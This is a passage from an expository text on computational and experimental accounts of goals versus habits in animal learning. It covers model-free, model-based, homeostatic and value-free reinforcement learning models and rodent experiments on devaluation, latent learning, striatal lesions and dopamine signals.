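*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls this way of learning "caching", because the rat stores a single number for each action, separate from the outcome that produced it. While the experimenter is feeding the rat, it may well learn that pellets are now worth little, but this doesn't change the number for pressing the lever. Even if the lever still delivered pellets, the first unwanted pellet would lower only the number for entering the tray, and the number for pressing would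 start to fall on the next trial.

### Planning

Model-based learning stores what each action leads to, and calculates values when the rat needs them:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the learned probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and the sum runs over every possible s′. If the trial ends at s′, V(s′) is R(s′), the present worth of that ending. Otherwise V(s′) is the value of the best action available there, which the rat calculates in the same way. The trained rat has learned that pressing leads to a pellet in the tray and that entering the tray then leads to eating. If eating is worth 1, pressing is worth 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the same as its stored value. A planning rat and a caching rat therefore behave alike before the feeding. Feeding lowers the worth of eating to 0, so the planning rat's next calculation gives pressing a value of 0.

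This is the kind of mechanism that a teleological account requires, but it takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each of ten steps, the planner has 1,024 sequences to evaluate.

The "successor representation" can pass the same test with less computation. It stores how often each later situation follows the present one and multiplies these frequencies by current rewards. The rat has stored that eating follows pressing, so when eating loses its value, pressing does too, without any step-by-step search. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that early experiments on revaluing outcomes changed only the rewards, so either method could explain the results. Changing the sequence of events would distinguish the two. Suppose the rat learns, with no lever present, that a pellet dropping into the tray no longer means that it can eat. A planner would combine this with its knowledge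 of the lever and stop pressing, but a rat using the successor representation would keep pressing because its stored frequency of eating after pressing would be out of date.

### Repetition without value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2018), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit needs no estimate of reward at all. Their rule strengthens whatever the animal did. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes a rule of this kind separately for each action:

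H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1 − H(s, a)) for the action taken

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) + α (0 − H(s, b)) for each other action b

H is again habit strength, but the equation has no term for reward. With α = 0.1 and H starting at 0, twenty presses in a row bring H to 0.88. Hull's equation gives the same value, but Hull counted only rewarded presses. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) traces the idea to Thorndike's law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a response.

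A rat with only this rule would repeat its first accidental movements forever, so the model needs another system to find useful actions. In Miller, Ludvig and colleagues' chapter *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a value-based system chooses the lever while pressing it brings a reward, and the habit system learns from those choices. They simulated an agent whose action A brought a reward half the time and whose action B never did, then swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The value-based system soon favoured B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for some time.

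Caching and value-free habit both predict that the fed rat will press. Their predictions would differ if the lever still delivered pellets that the rat didn't want. Each press would then lower the stored value of pressing but increase its habit strength.

Miller and colleagues would also classify caching, like planning, as goal-directed rather than habitual, because both estimate future reward and seem to use largely overlapping brain circuits. But a rat that acts on a cached reward estimate, like the Atari-playing program DQN, is not pursuing a goal in the narrow sense used here.

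### Reward as relief of a need

Model-free learning takes the reward r as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They describe that state as a list of levels, such as blood sugar and temperature, and define drive as its distance from the set points:

D(h) = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

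The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and k is what the outcome adds to each level. The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance.

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, a pellet adds 2, and n = m = 1. At level 6 the drive is 4. A pellet raises the level to 8 and lowers the drive to 2, so the reward for eating is +2. At level 10 the drive is 0, and a pellet raises the level to 12 and the drive to 2, so the reward is −2.

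If n = m = 1, a pellet is worth 2 to every rat at level 8 or below, however hungry. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, the pellet is worth 12 at level 6 and 20 at level 4. A second need then reduces the value of food. If the rat at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the pellet is worth about 6 instead of 12. In Hull's equation, thirst would instead increase the tendency to press.

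The theory also fixes other problems with Hull's. Food injected into a vein satisfies a need, but animals don't find it rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates k from taste and smell and calculates the reward from this estimate, before digestion changes the body's state. That would also explain why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. A light that predicts food can also become valuable through prediction errors, although it relieves no need itself.

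### The first press after feeding

Suppose the rat began every training trial at level 6 and feeding has since brought it to level 10. The table gives the strength or value of pressing under each rule.

| Rule | Before feeding | After feeding | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of effect | strong bond | same bond | presses as before |
| Hull's product | 0.88 × 4 = 3.5 | 0.88 × 0 = 0 | no tendency to press |
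| Stored values | 1 | 1 | presses as before |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | no reason to press |
| Value-free habit | 0.88 | 0.88 | presses as before |
| Homeostatic reward, value stored for the lever only | +2 | +2 | presses as before |
| Homeostatic reward, value stored for the lever and the energy level | +2 | −2 if it has often pressed when full, otherwise unlearned | avoids pressing only if it has learned to |
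| Homeostatic reward with planning | +2 | −2 | avoids pressing |

The homeostatic rule gives three answers because it defines the reward but not what the rat's policy takes as input. If the only input is the sight of the lever, the full rat looks up the value it learned when hungry, and the −2 can't affect its behaviour until it has eaten a pellet it didn't need. In Keramati and Gutkin's model the internal state is also an input, so pressing at level 6 and pressing at level 10 have separate values. A rat that has often pressed when full will have learned the value at level 10. If it was always hungry during training, whether it presses the first time it is full will depend on chance or on how it generalises from level 6. The planner doesn't need experience of pressing when full, because it predicts a pellet, adds 2 to its current level and finds that the result would be worse.

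Keramati and Gutkin describe another theory, incentive salience, in which the animal multiplies a value learned in some reference state by a factor for its present need. If that factor is zero, the rat stops pressing the lever at once, even if it has never been near one while full. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* builds on the homeostatic theory to explain how the brain might make such adjustments.

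In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) count an action as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A rat that stored a separate value for pressing a lever at each level of hunger would seem to meet the second condition but not the first, so a rat's refusal to press when full is weak evidence that it has a goal. A more informative test would be to train the rat on two levers that give different foods, then feed it only one of the foods. If the rat then avoided only the lever for that food, general hunger couldn't explain it, because hunger is the same whichever lever the rat approaches.

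### Choosing between planning and stored values

One rat may have both a planner and a cache, and then something has to settle which of them controls the lever. Daw and colleagues associate planning mainly with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and stored values with the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region. They propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. Each system keeps a probability distribution over the true value of an action instead of a single number, and the distribution with the smaller variance wins:

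Q(s, a) = mean of Q_plan if Var(Q_plan) < Var(Q_stored), otherwise mean of Q_stored

The variance here measures uncertainty about the true value, not randomness in the reward. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict the outcome of each press.

The planner makes better use of limited experience, because a single discovery about the tray changes the calculated value of every action that leads there. But each further step of the search adds error, since no brain can examine every branch. A stored value takes many trials to become accurate, because information passes back only one step at a time, but looking it up adds hardly any error. Both systems gradually give old evidence less weight because the world may have changed, so neither becomes completely certain.

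In simulations with one lever and one food, the planner's estimates were more certain than the cache's early in training. After long training, the cache's estimates were more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but the planner's were still more certain for entering the tray, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the agent had less experience of each, and the planner kept control of both steps. The simulated rats therefore continued to press for devalued food only after long training on the simple task, the pattern Daw and colleagues wanted to explain.

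On this account, habit and planning are different approximate methods for obtaining the same reward, so a habit isn't an irrational impulse that gets in the way of planning. But the more certain system, which determines the action, can be wrong. The variance of the habit system's stored value reflects past presses, so feeding the rat elsewhere doesn't increase it. If the stored value of pressing is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and the planner's estimate is 0 with a variance of 0.02, the rat will press even when it is full.

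The proposal requires an arbitrator, some process in the brain that compares the two systems. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) point out that evidence for an arbitrator is still limited and offer a model without one. The rat's preference for each action starts at a level proportional to its habit strength and changes as the rat considers one goal after another. The rat takes the first action whose preference reaches a threshold. After feeding, food comes to mind less often, so the preference for pressing rises more slowly. A strong habit, however, starts so close to the threshold that goals have little time to affect the choice. The model also predicts that habitual responses will be faster, which Daw and colleagues' model does not address.

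*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trains two policies together and penalises one of them for complexity, instead of building in separate planning and caching systems. Under some settings, the simpler policy behaves like a model-free learner and the other like a planner. Under others, the policies are less clearly separated, and people also tend to fall between the two patterns.

### Does keeping a set point amount to having a goal?

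Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for an animal that discounts the future, collecting as much reward as possible and keeping the body as close as possible to its set points require the same behaviour. Write D₀ for the starting drive, and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. Each reward is the drop from one drive to the next, so the discounted total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

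If the path ends at the set point, collecting the terms gives

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation. Because D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the most reward is the one with the least deviation.

Suppose the rat starts at level 6 with γ = 0.9. If it eats two pellets straight away, its drive falls from 4 to 2 to 0 and its total reward is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. If it waits one step before eating, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42. Without discounting, both paths total 4. So would a path on which the rat first starved down to level 0 and then ate its way back up, because the later relief would exactly offset the earlier harm. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy. But the theorem is about discounted deviation, which gives little weight to harm in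 the distant future, so an animal that follows the rule with a low γ could accept a dangerous deficit next month in exchange for a little comfort today.

The theorem shows only that the same policy is best under both descriptions, which does not turn a drive into a goal. In a model-free version, the set point enters the calculation of reward, but the agent selects actions by stored values and never compares possible futures with the set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 such agents, each starting 30 units from the set point with no knowledge of which way to move. On average they settled at the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 trials.

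A model-free agent can seem to look ahead. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and animals that repeatedly receive a signal before an injection learn to warm themselves when the signal comes. After eight days, the injection hardly lowered their temperature. When the experimenters then gave the signal without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, the agent learns to warm up because doing so has led to smaller deviations from its set point over the following hours, so it doesn't have to represent the coming drop in temperature. Hull's theory could not explain why an animal would move away from its set point like this.

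In the planning version, by contrast, the rat predicts a pellet and works out how the pellet would affect its present hunger. The pellet is then a goal, and the drive determines its value. The rat need not represent or want the set point.

The equivalence also depends on accurate estimates of food's effect on the body. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward from very tasty food. If drive is the square of the deficit, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2k), where k is the amount the food adds. A bonus of 4 on a pellet that adds 2 would make the rat behave as if its set point were 11 instead of 10. It would still be maximising reward, but no longer keeping its body at the level it needs. The theory also applies only to rewards that affect a regulated bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave other rewards, including company and novelty, to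 future work.

### Starting from goals

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, reverse the usual order. Standard models first describe the situations an agent can be in and then attach rewards to them. Amir and colleagues start with a goal and let it determine which situations the agent needs to tell apart. An experience, in their terms, is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good form one "telic state":

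S_g = Δ(X) / ~_g

Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over possible experiences, ~_g means "equally good according to goal g", and the slash means that distributions that are equally good are grouped together. In their example, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass the café from the others.

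Learning then means bringing the experiences that a policy produces closer to a desired telic state. Amir and colleagues measure the remaining distance with

d(π, S) = min over P in S of Σ P(x) log( P(x) / P_π(x) )

P_π(x) is the probability of experience x under policy π, and the minimum is the distance to the member of S closest to the agent's current behaviour. Suppose a hungry rat's desired telic state is to eat on 90 per cent of trials, and pressing a lever always produces a pellet. If the rat presses on half the trials, the distance is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, using natural logarithms. At 70 per cent the distance is 0.12, and at 90 per cent it is 0. Changing the policy step by step to reduce this distance makes the rat press more often.

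After feeding, the rat might rank resting above eating, and pressing would no longer bring it closer to what it wants. But the equations don't explain why a full rat changes its ranking, so the model needs something like a drive.

An earlier paper, *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024), estimated goals from the choices of rats that poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. It scored each rat's experiences by three weighted differences: large against small amounts, short against long delays, and right against left. The best-fitting weights favoured large amounts and short delays more strongly for real rats than for simulated rats choosing at random. This shows that the rats' choices tended to bring them better rewards. A model-free learner would show the same tendency, so the result isn't evidence that the rats represented a goal.

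Any theory that begins with goals has to explain where they come from. One proposal in philosophy and cognitive science is that, for people at least, reward consists in achieving acquired goals, such as the well-being of one's children. De Font-Reaulx (2026) objects in *Evidentialism about Reward* that this leads to a regress. If someone learned to care about a goal for its own sake, the learning process must have been optimising something. If that was the achievement of an earlier acquired goal, the same question arises about the earlier goal. Amir and colleagues raise a similar problem about choosing goals, since the value that would guide the choice is supposed to depend on the goal.

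The regress stops if some rewards are innate, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. De Font-Reaulx objects that science and love would then be only means to food, sex and safety, and that the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced the reward signal. He proposes instead that the mind tries to estimate and increase a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that reward signals are evidence about it, as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. The button's signal would then be misleading, like an optical illusion. The proposal explains why someone might want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it contains. But it defines basic value only by its role in motivation, so it doesn't explain why a mind would track one such quantity and not another.

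Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose goals by how useful the resulting telic states are. A goal is "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach all of the goal's telic states through limited changes to its policy. At the start of a chess game, developing one's pieces is a more useful goal than checkmate, because a player can't yet plan a route to checkmate. They argue that controllability is desirable whatever the goal, so it needs no further goal to justify it. On its own, however, this criterion would favour being indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent has a single telic state and is already in it. The model must therefore also assign value to finer distinctions, and controllability can't explain which distinctions are worth making.

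The regress shows that acquired goals can't be the source of all learning, but animals could still have goals. A rat could begin with innate rewards for relieving hunger, learn from them how levers and pellets work, and then plan to get a pellet. It is much harder to explain how a person comes to value something that relieves no bodily need, and none of these models does so in detail.

### What a working model can establish

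A model that reproduces a behaviour shows that its mechanism is sufficient for that behaviour, which can be enough to refute a claim that another mechanism is necessary. For example, Keramati and Gutkin's simulation challenges the claim that preparing for the cold requires a representation of the cold, because a model-free learner in the simulation would also prepare for it.

A successful simulation does not show that an animal works the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Caching and value-free repetition each make a simulated rat keep pressing for food it doesn't want, and Zhang and colleagues get the same result without an arbitrator. Planning and the successor representation each make the rat stop. The models are also flexible: Keramati and Gutkin chose their exponents to fit several known facts about motivation, and added the bonus T to fit overeating.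 Daw and colleagues say they aimed for a unifying explanation of general patterns rather than a close numerical fit.

To support one mechanism over another, experimenters need cases where the models disagree. Suppose a rat has been pressing a lever for one gram of food at a time and the portion drops to an eighth of a gram. Older feedback models, in which the animal presses whenever its internal level falls below the set point, predict that the rat will switch directly from a slow steady rate to a fast one. Keramati and Gutkin predict a brief burst of even faster pressing in between, because the rat waits as long as it would after a full gram and then has to make up the shortfall. Daw and colleagues make a prediction about actions that become sensitive to devaluation only if the animal has already tasted the food while not wanting it. They think this experience makes the planner's estimates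 certain enough to override the cached values, so an animal whose caching system has been disabled by brain damage should not need it.

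## Experiments on rats and mice

Psychologists began to look for such cases in the 1920s by taking the food out of the maze. Dolan and Dayan recount that stimulus-response theorists often compared a trained animal to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. If food makes these connections, a rat that runs through a maze without food should learn nothing about it.

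### Learning a maze without food

Hugh Blodgett (1929) ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors (turns into blind alleys). Another group found food only from the third day, and the remaining group only from the seventh. Until then, these rats ate in their home cages some time after each run. Their errors hardly fell while the maze had no food, but dropped sharply the day after they first found food in it.

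Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) repeated the experiment in a maze with fourteen choice points. They fed one group in the maze from the start, never fed a second group there, and began to feed a third group on day 11. The third group quickly caught up with the group fed from the start, and then did slightly better. One or two meals could hardly have strengthened the correct turns as much as eleven or twelve had. The rats must have learned something about the maze during the ten days without food, but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

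These results refute any theory that makes food necessary for learning. But the unfed rats' errors also fell a little, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. The psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl used such small improvements in a reply that Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, considers the best from Hull's side. In their account, while the maze is empty, the rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the true path than of entering blind alleys. Once it has found food, the sight of the maze arouses an extra drive, which multiplies the existing habits, so errors fall abruptly even though the rat has no map. For example, if the habit strengths are 0.5 for the true path and 0.4 for a blind alley, raising the drive from 2 to 6 widens the gap between the two tendencies from 0.2 to 0.6.

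Jensen's own experiments tested a related idea, that rats learn to avoid blind alleys because the alleys confine them. He let some rats explore a maze without food for six hours over two days, while others stayed in a small practice maze, and then put food in the large maze for both groups. In a study of 21 rats, the explorers took more direct routes to the food. When Jensen closed off the blind alleys during exploration, another 21 rats gained nothing from exploring. Exploration also did not help in a study of 50 rats that used a honeycomb of hexagonal alleys with no blind ends and no single correct route, although a rat with a map should have benefited there too. These groups were small enough to hide a modest benefit, but Jensen's results suggest that a dislike of dead ends explains at least part of the behavior that seemed to show a map. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*,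 a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists as a persistent error the claim that latent learning unequivocally proves that learning needs no reinforcement.

Positing more habits doesn't so easily explain why a rat changes direction when its needs change. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. When they later made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty, each group tended to choose the arm with what it needed on the first trial. But in another experiment, published in 1946, they trained thirsty rats in such a maze and then made them hungry, and the rats kept going to the water. Jensen describes the results of experiments that switch animals between needs as highly contradictory. A theory that says rats represent outcomes has to explain why they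 sometimes fail to switch, perhaps because a thirsty rat pays little attention to food, while a theory that says they don't has to explain why they sometimes succeed.

The evidence for shortcuts has also weakened. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered eighteen paths that fanned out from the start. About a third of the rats chose a path that led almost directly to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the later attempts to repeat this result and found that it replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts in this maze.

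### A reward that meets no need

Hull also claimed that events are reinforcing because they reduce a drive. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby (1950) tested this by giving hungry rats water sweetened with saccharin, which supplies no energy. The rats learned to choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that led to the sweet water, although drinking it did not reduce their need for food.

A defender of Hull could answer that sweetness had become rewarding by association, because it had accompanied nourishment since the rats first drank their mothers' milk. But that association should weaken as a rat keeps drinking saccharin, which doesn't nourish it, and Sheffield and Roby saw no such decline. Sheffield came to think that the act of eating or drinking is itself the reinforcer, a hypothesis that *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* discusses alongside Hull's theory. That can't be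 the whole explanation either, because when Neal Miller and Marion Kessen (1952) piped milk directly into rats' stomachs, the rats still learned which way to turn for it, though more slowly than rats that drank it.

Drive theorists therefore have to concede that an event can reinforce behaviour without meeting a need. Keramati and Gutkin do so by assuming that the brain estimates from a food's taste how much good it will do. But the saccharin study doesn't support a teleological account, because sweetness could strengthen a bond between a junction and a left turn just as well as calories could, without the rat having to think of the sweet water as it turns.

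### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) tested whether a rat presses a lever because of the food it expects. Their hungry rats received two kinds of food pellet in the same box, one for pressing the lever and the other regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and used injections of lithium chloride to make the rats ill after eating one of the foods, until they refused it. For half the rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the others it was the free food. When the lever was returned, pressing it no longer delivered food.

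The rats that had lost their taste for the earned food pressed the lever less than the rats that had lost their taste for the free food. Both groups had been ill equally often, and both had learned to refuse a food they associated with the box, so the difference must have come from knowledge of which food the lever produced. Neither a bond between lever and press nor a cached value includes that knowledge. This is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments that a rat can act for a goal. But the rats that no longer wanted the earned food did not stop pressing altogether, so some of their pressing may already have been habit.

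Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Devaluing the pellets reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 of them, but not in rats that had earned 500. The overtrained rats kept pressing even though they would have refused to eat the food. If the early presses are for a goal, the late presses apparently are not, even though they look the same. A teleologist therefore can't infer that an action has a goal from the fact that it once had one. Daw and colleagues built their account of competing systems to explain this change.

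Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe an experiment in which rats learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter lets them eat their fill of one food, then offers both the lever and the chain, but neither produces food. The rats mostly avoid the action that used to produce the food they have just eaten, so general hunger can't explain their choice. Other experimenters have found that rats trained on different actions for different foods often remain sensitive to devaluation even after very long training, as Daw and colleagues' simulations also showed.

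Contingency degradation leaves the food's value unchanged but breaks its connection with the action. A rat that has learned to press a lever for pellets begins to receive the same pellets when it isn't pressing. Mannella and colleagues report that it then presses less. A bare stimulus-response bond doesn't predict this, since presses still bring food. In versions with two levers and two foods, the free food mainly reduces pressing on the lever that produces the same food, which suggests that the free pellets don't simply distract the rat. Contingency degradation is weaker evidence of a goal than devaluation, however, because the rat experiences the free food over several sessions with the lever present. A rat that relies on cached action values could therefore gradually learn that resting is as rewarding as pressing.

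### Is a failure to respond to devaluation a habit?

Experimenters usually conclude that a rat is acting from habit when devaluing the reward doesn't change its behavior. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that this treats the absence of a difference as proof of habit. A rat that was confused or less able to plan would also ignore devaluation. They wanted positive evidence that a particular stimulus was triggering a particular response.

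Twenty rats were trained in a box with two levers. When a noise played and a light shone steadily, only one lever produced sugar pellets. When a clicker sounded and the light flashed, only the other did. After six such sessions with pellets at unpredictable intervals, the rats ate pellets freely on three days and were then injected, half with lithium chloride and half with a harmless salt solution. In a test without pellets, both groups pressed the lever that matched the signal much more than the other lever, and the rats that now avoided the pellets pressed as much as the rest. Confusion can't explain this result, because confused rats would not have chosen the matching lever. When the levers began to deliver pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others and left more of their pellets uneaten, which confirms that the injections had worked.

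In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one of the signals unreliable for the last three training sessions, so that pressing was rewarded during only half its presentations. Devaluation then reduced pressing during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. In the same box and on the same day, the same rat seems to have pressed one lever for the pellets and the other out of habit, so it makes little sense to ask whether rats in general are goal-directed. The result also suggests that a habit depends on how consistently a signal goes with a rewarded response as well as on how many rewards the animal has earned, since these rats became insensitive to devaluation after a few sessions.

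Most of this evidence comes from hungry rats in boxes with one or two levers and little else to do. Turner and Balleine kept their rats at about 90 to 95 per cent of normal weight. Hunger probably makes rats seek food more persistently, and few signals outside a laboratory always mean that the same response will be rewarded. How quickly habits form in these boxes is therefore a poor guide to how much of a wild rat's behaviour is habitual.

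### Damage to the striatum

If goal-directed actions and habits depend on different processes, damage to part of the brain might remove one and spare the other. The relevant region is the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and receives much of the cortex's output. Mannella and colleagues link habits to the outer part of the striatum, the dorsolateral striatum, and goal-directed action to a network that includes the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum.

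Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on a schedule that produces habits, then gave them an aversion to the sugar. In a test without sugar, intact rats kept pressing. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less, as if they had never formed the habit. In experiments published in 2005, Yin and colleagues trained rats on two levers with two foods, a procedure that normally keeps rats sensitive to outcomes. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum removed the effects of both devaluation and contingency degradation.

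| Rats | Training | Effect of devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | one lever, habit-forming schedule | none |
| Dorsolateral damage | one lever, habit-forming schedule | press less |
| Intact | two levers, two foods | press less for the unwanted food |
| Rear dorsomedial damage | two levers, two foods | none |

The objection about negative evidence applies to the last row, since an injury could leave a rat unable to remember which lever produced which food without giving it a habit. It doesn't apply to the dorsolateral damage, which made rats more responsive to the value of the food, because a general impairment would be unlikely to do that. The intact rats in the first row must therefore still have had the knowledge they needed to stop, but something else controlled their pressing. Neither goals nor habits alone can easily explain this pattern.

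The division only partly captures the two accounts. Mannella and colleagues point out that a rat choosing between two levers after devaluation also needs the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, and the basolateral amygdala, which helps attach value to foods and signals. They propose that the accumbens combines different kinds of value, including the appeal of novelty, and so helps the prefrontal cortex select a goal. If they are right, drives and goals are stages of one process, as in Keramati and Gutkin's planning rat.

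### A repulsive cue that rats suddenly approach

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the opposite of devaluation by making a bad outcome good. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever came out of the wall, the tube delivered salt water about three times as salty as the sea. When another lever came out of the opposite wall, it delivered sugar water. A third lever signalled nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

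After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt, a state laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day the levers came out without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and continued to ignore the lever that signalled nothing. They had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. When they tasted it later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

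A cached value can't explain the rats' first approach to the lever. Every pairing had ended in disgust, so the lever's stored value was negative and could rise only after a better experience. A value-free habit would have made the rats retreat, as they usually had when the lever appeared. In Hull's theory, the new need would have multiplied this tendency to retreat.

Incentive salience theory, which adjusts learned values for present need, was designed for cases like this. But multiplying the learned value by a need factor is not enough, because a negative value multiplied by any positive factor remains negative. Robinson and Berridge therefore use a version that adds the logarithm of the need factor to the learned value, so that a large enough need can make the total positive. For the change to affect only the salt lever, the rat must also remember which taste that lever predicted. Robinson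 and Berridge conclude that the rats recalled the sensation of saltiness and gave it a new value based on their present condition.

This result is a serious problem for a non-teleological account, because a represented outcome and its current value changed what the rats did. But it does not fully support a teleological account either. Gnawing the lever had never produced salt and could not, so the rats were drawn to the lever as a signal and were not choosing an action as a means to an end. In several earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that produced salt failed to choose it when they first needed salt, and chose it only after tasting salt in their new condition. Other rats did press more on a lever that they associated with salt. If rats plan, their plans often seem to rely on remembered enjoyment, while their attraction to signals can change at once.

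On the drive account, the reward from a salty taste depends on the body's state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by adding a measure of sodium need to a reinforcement learner. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides some support from recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. The taste of salt reduced these neurons' activity in rats with normal sodium levels but increased it in sodium-depleted rats, by more than sugar had. The model explains why salt becomes rewarding once the rat tastes it. To approach the lever before tasting the salt, the learner would also have to predict the salt and evaluate it in advance, as Keramati and Gutkin's planning version could.

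### Dopamine and surprise

Experimenters can also use dopamine to observe learning as it happens. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the discovery, published in 1997, that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys behaved much like the prediction error in model-free learning. They fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food normally learns little about a light that accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer surprising. When experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rat did learn about the light.

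These findings fit cached values so well that many researchers came to see dopamine as a signal only about reward. Two sets of recordings published in 2025 showed errors about something other than reward.

### A signal that reinforces repetition

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to start each trial by putting their noses in a central port, which set off a burst of tones. Water was available on one side if most of the tones were high, and on the other if most were low. The experimenters focused on the tail of the striatum, the rear part, which receives information about sounds. Eleven mice in which they destroyed this region before training learned more slowly than ten controls and never became as accurate. Removing only the dopamine neurons that connect to it had a similar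 effect.

They then measured dopamine with a protein that glows in its presence. In the lower striatum, dopamine rose and fell with reward, as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in the speed or angle of their movements didn't account for most of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous occasion. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the familiar movement grew again. The response did not change significantly when the mice received more or less water than they expected.

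The signal therefore seems to measure the difference between a mouse's action and the action expected after that sound. Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error. Miller and colleagues' value-free habits would need this kind of signal.

To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose the opposite side. The stimulation did not immediately push them toward that side, so it appears to have changed what they learned. It had no such effect when it came with the outcome instead of the choice. Mice also did not seek out a place where they received it, which suggests that they did not find it pleasant. Without stimulation, mice were more likely to repeat a choice, and to follow a similar path, after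 a trial with a larger natural dopamine response.

A theory that attributes all learning to reward prediction errors would have to be revised to include action prediction errors. But in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner that used only action prediction errors never mastered the task. Combining it with a reward-based learner sped up learning once the latter had begun to favour the correct side. The mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and began to affect choices consistently once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

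The experiment doesn't show whether the mice ever had water as a goal. Greenstreet and colleagues link reward prediction errors with goal-directed learning and action prediction errors with habit. But the reward-based part of their model uses stored estimates, so it also wouldn't adjust immediately if water became worthless. Showing that the repeated choices were habits in the sense used here would require a devaluation test, which they did not report for these mice.

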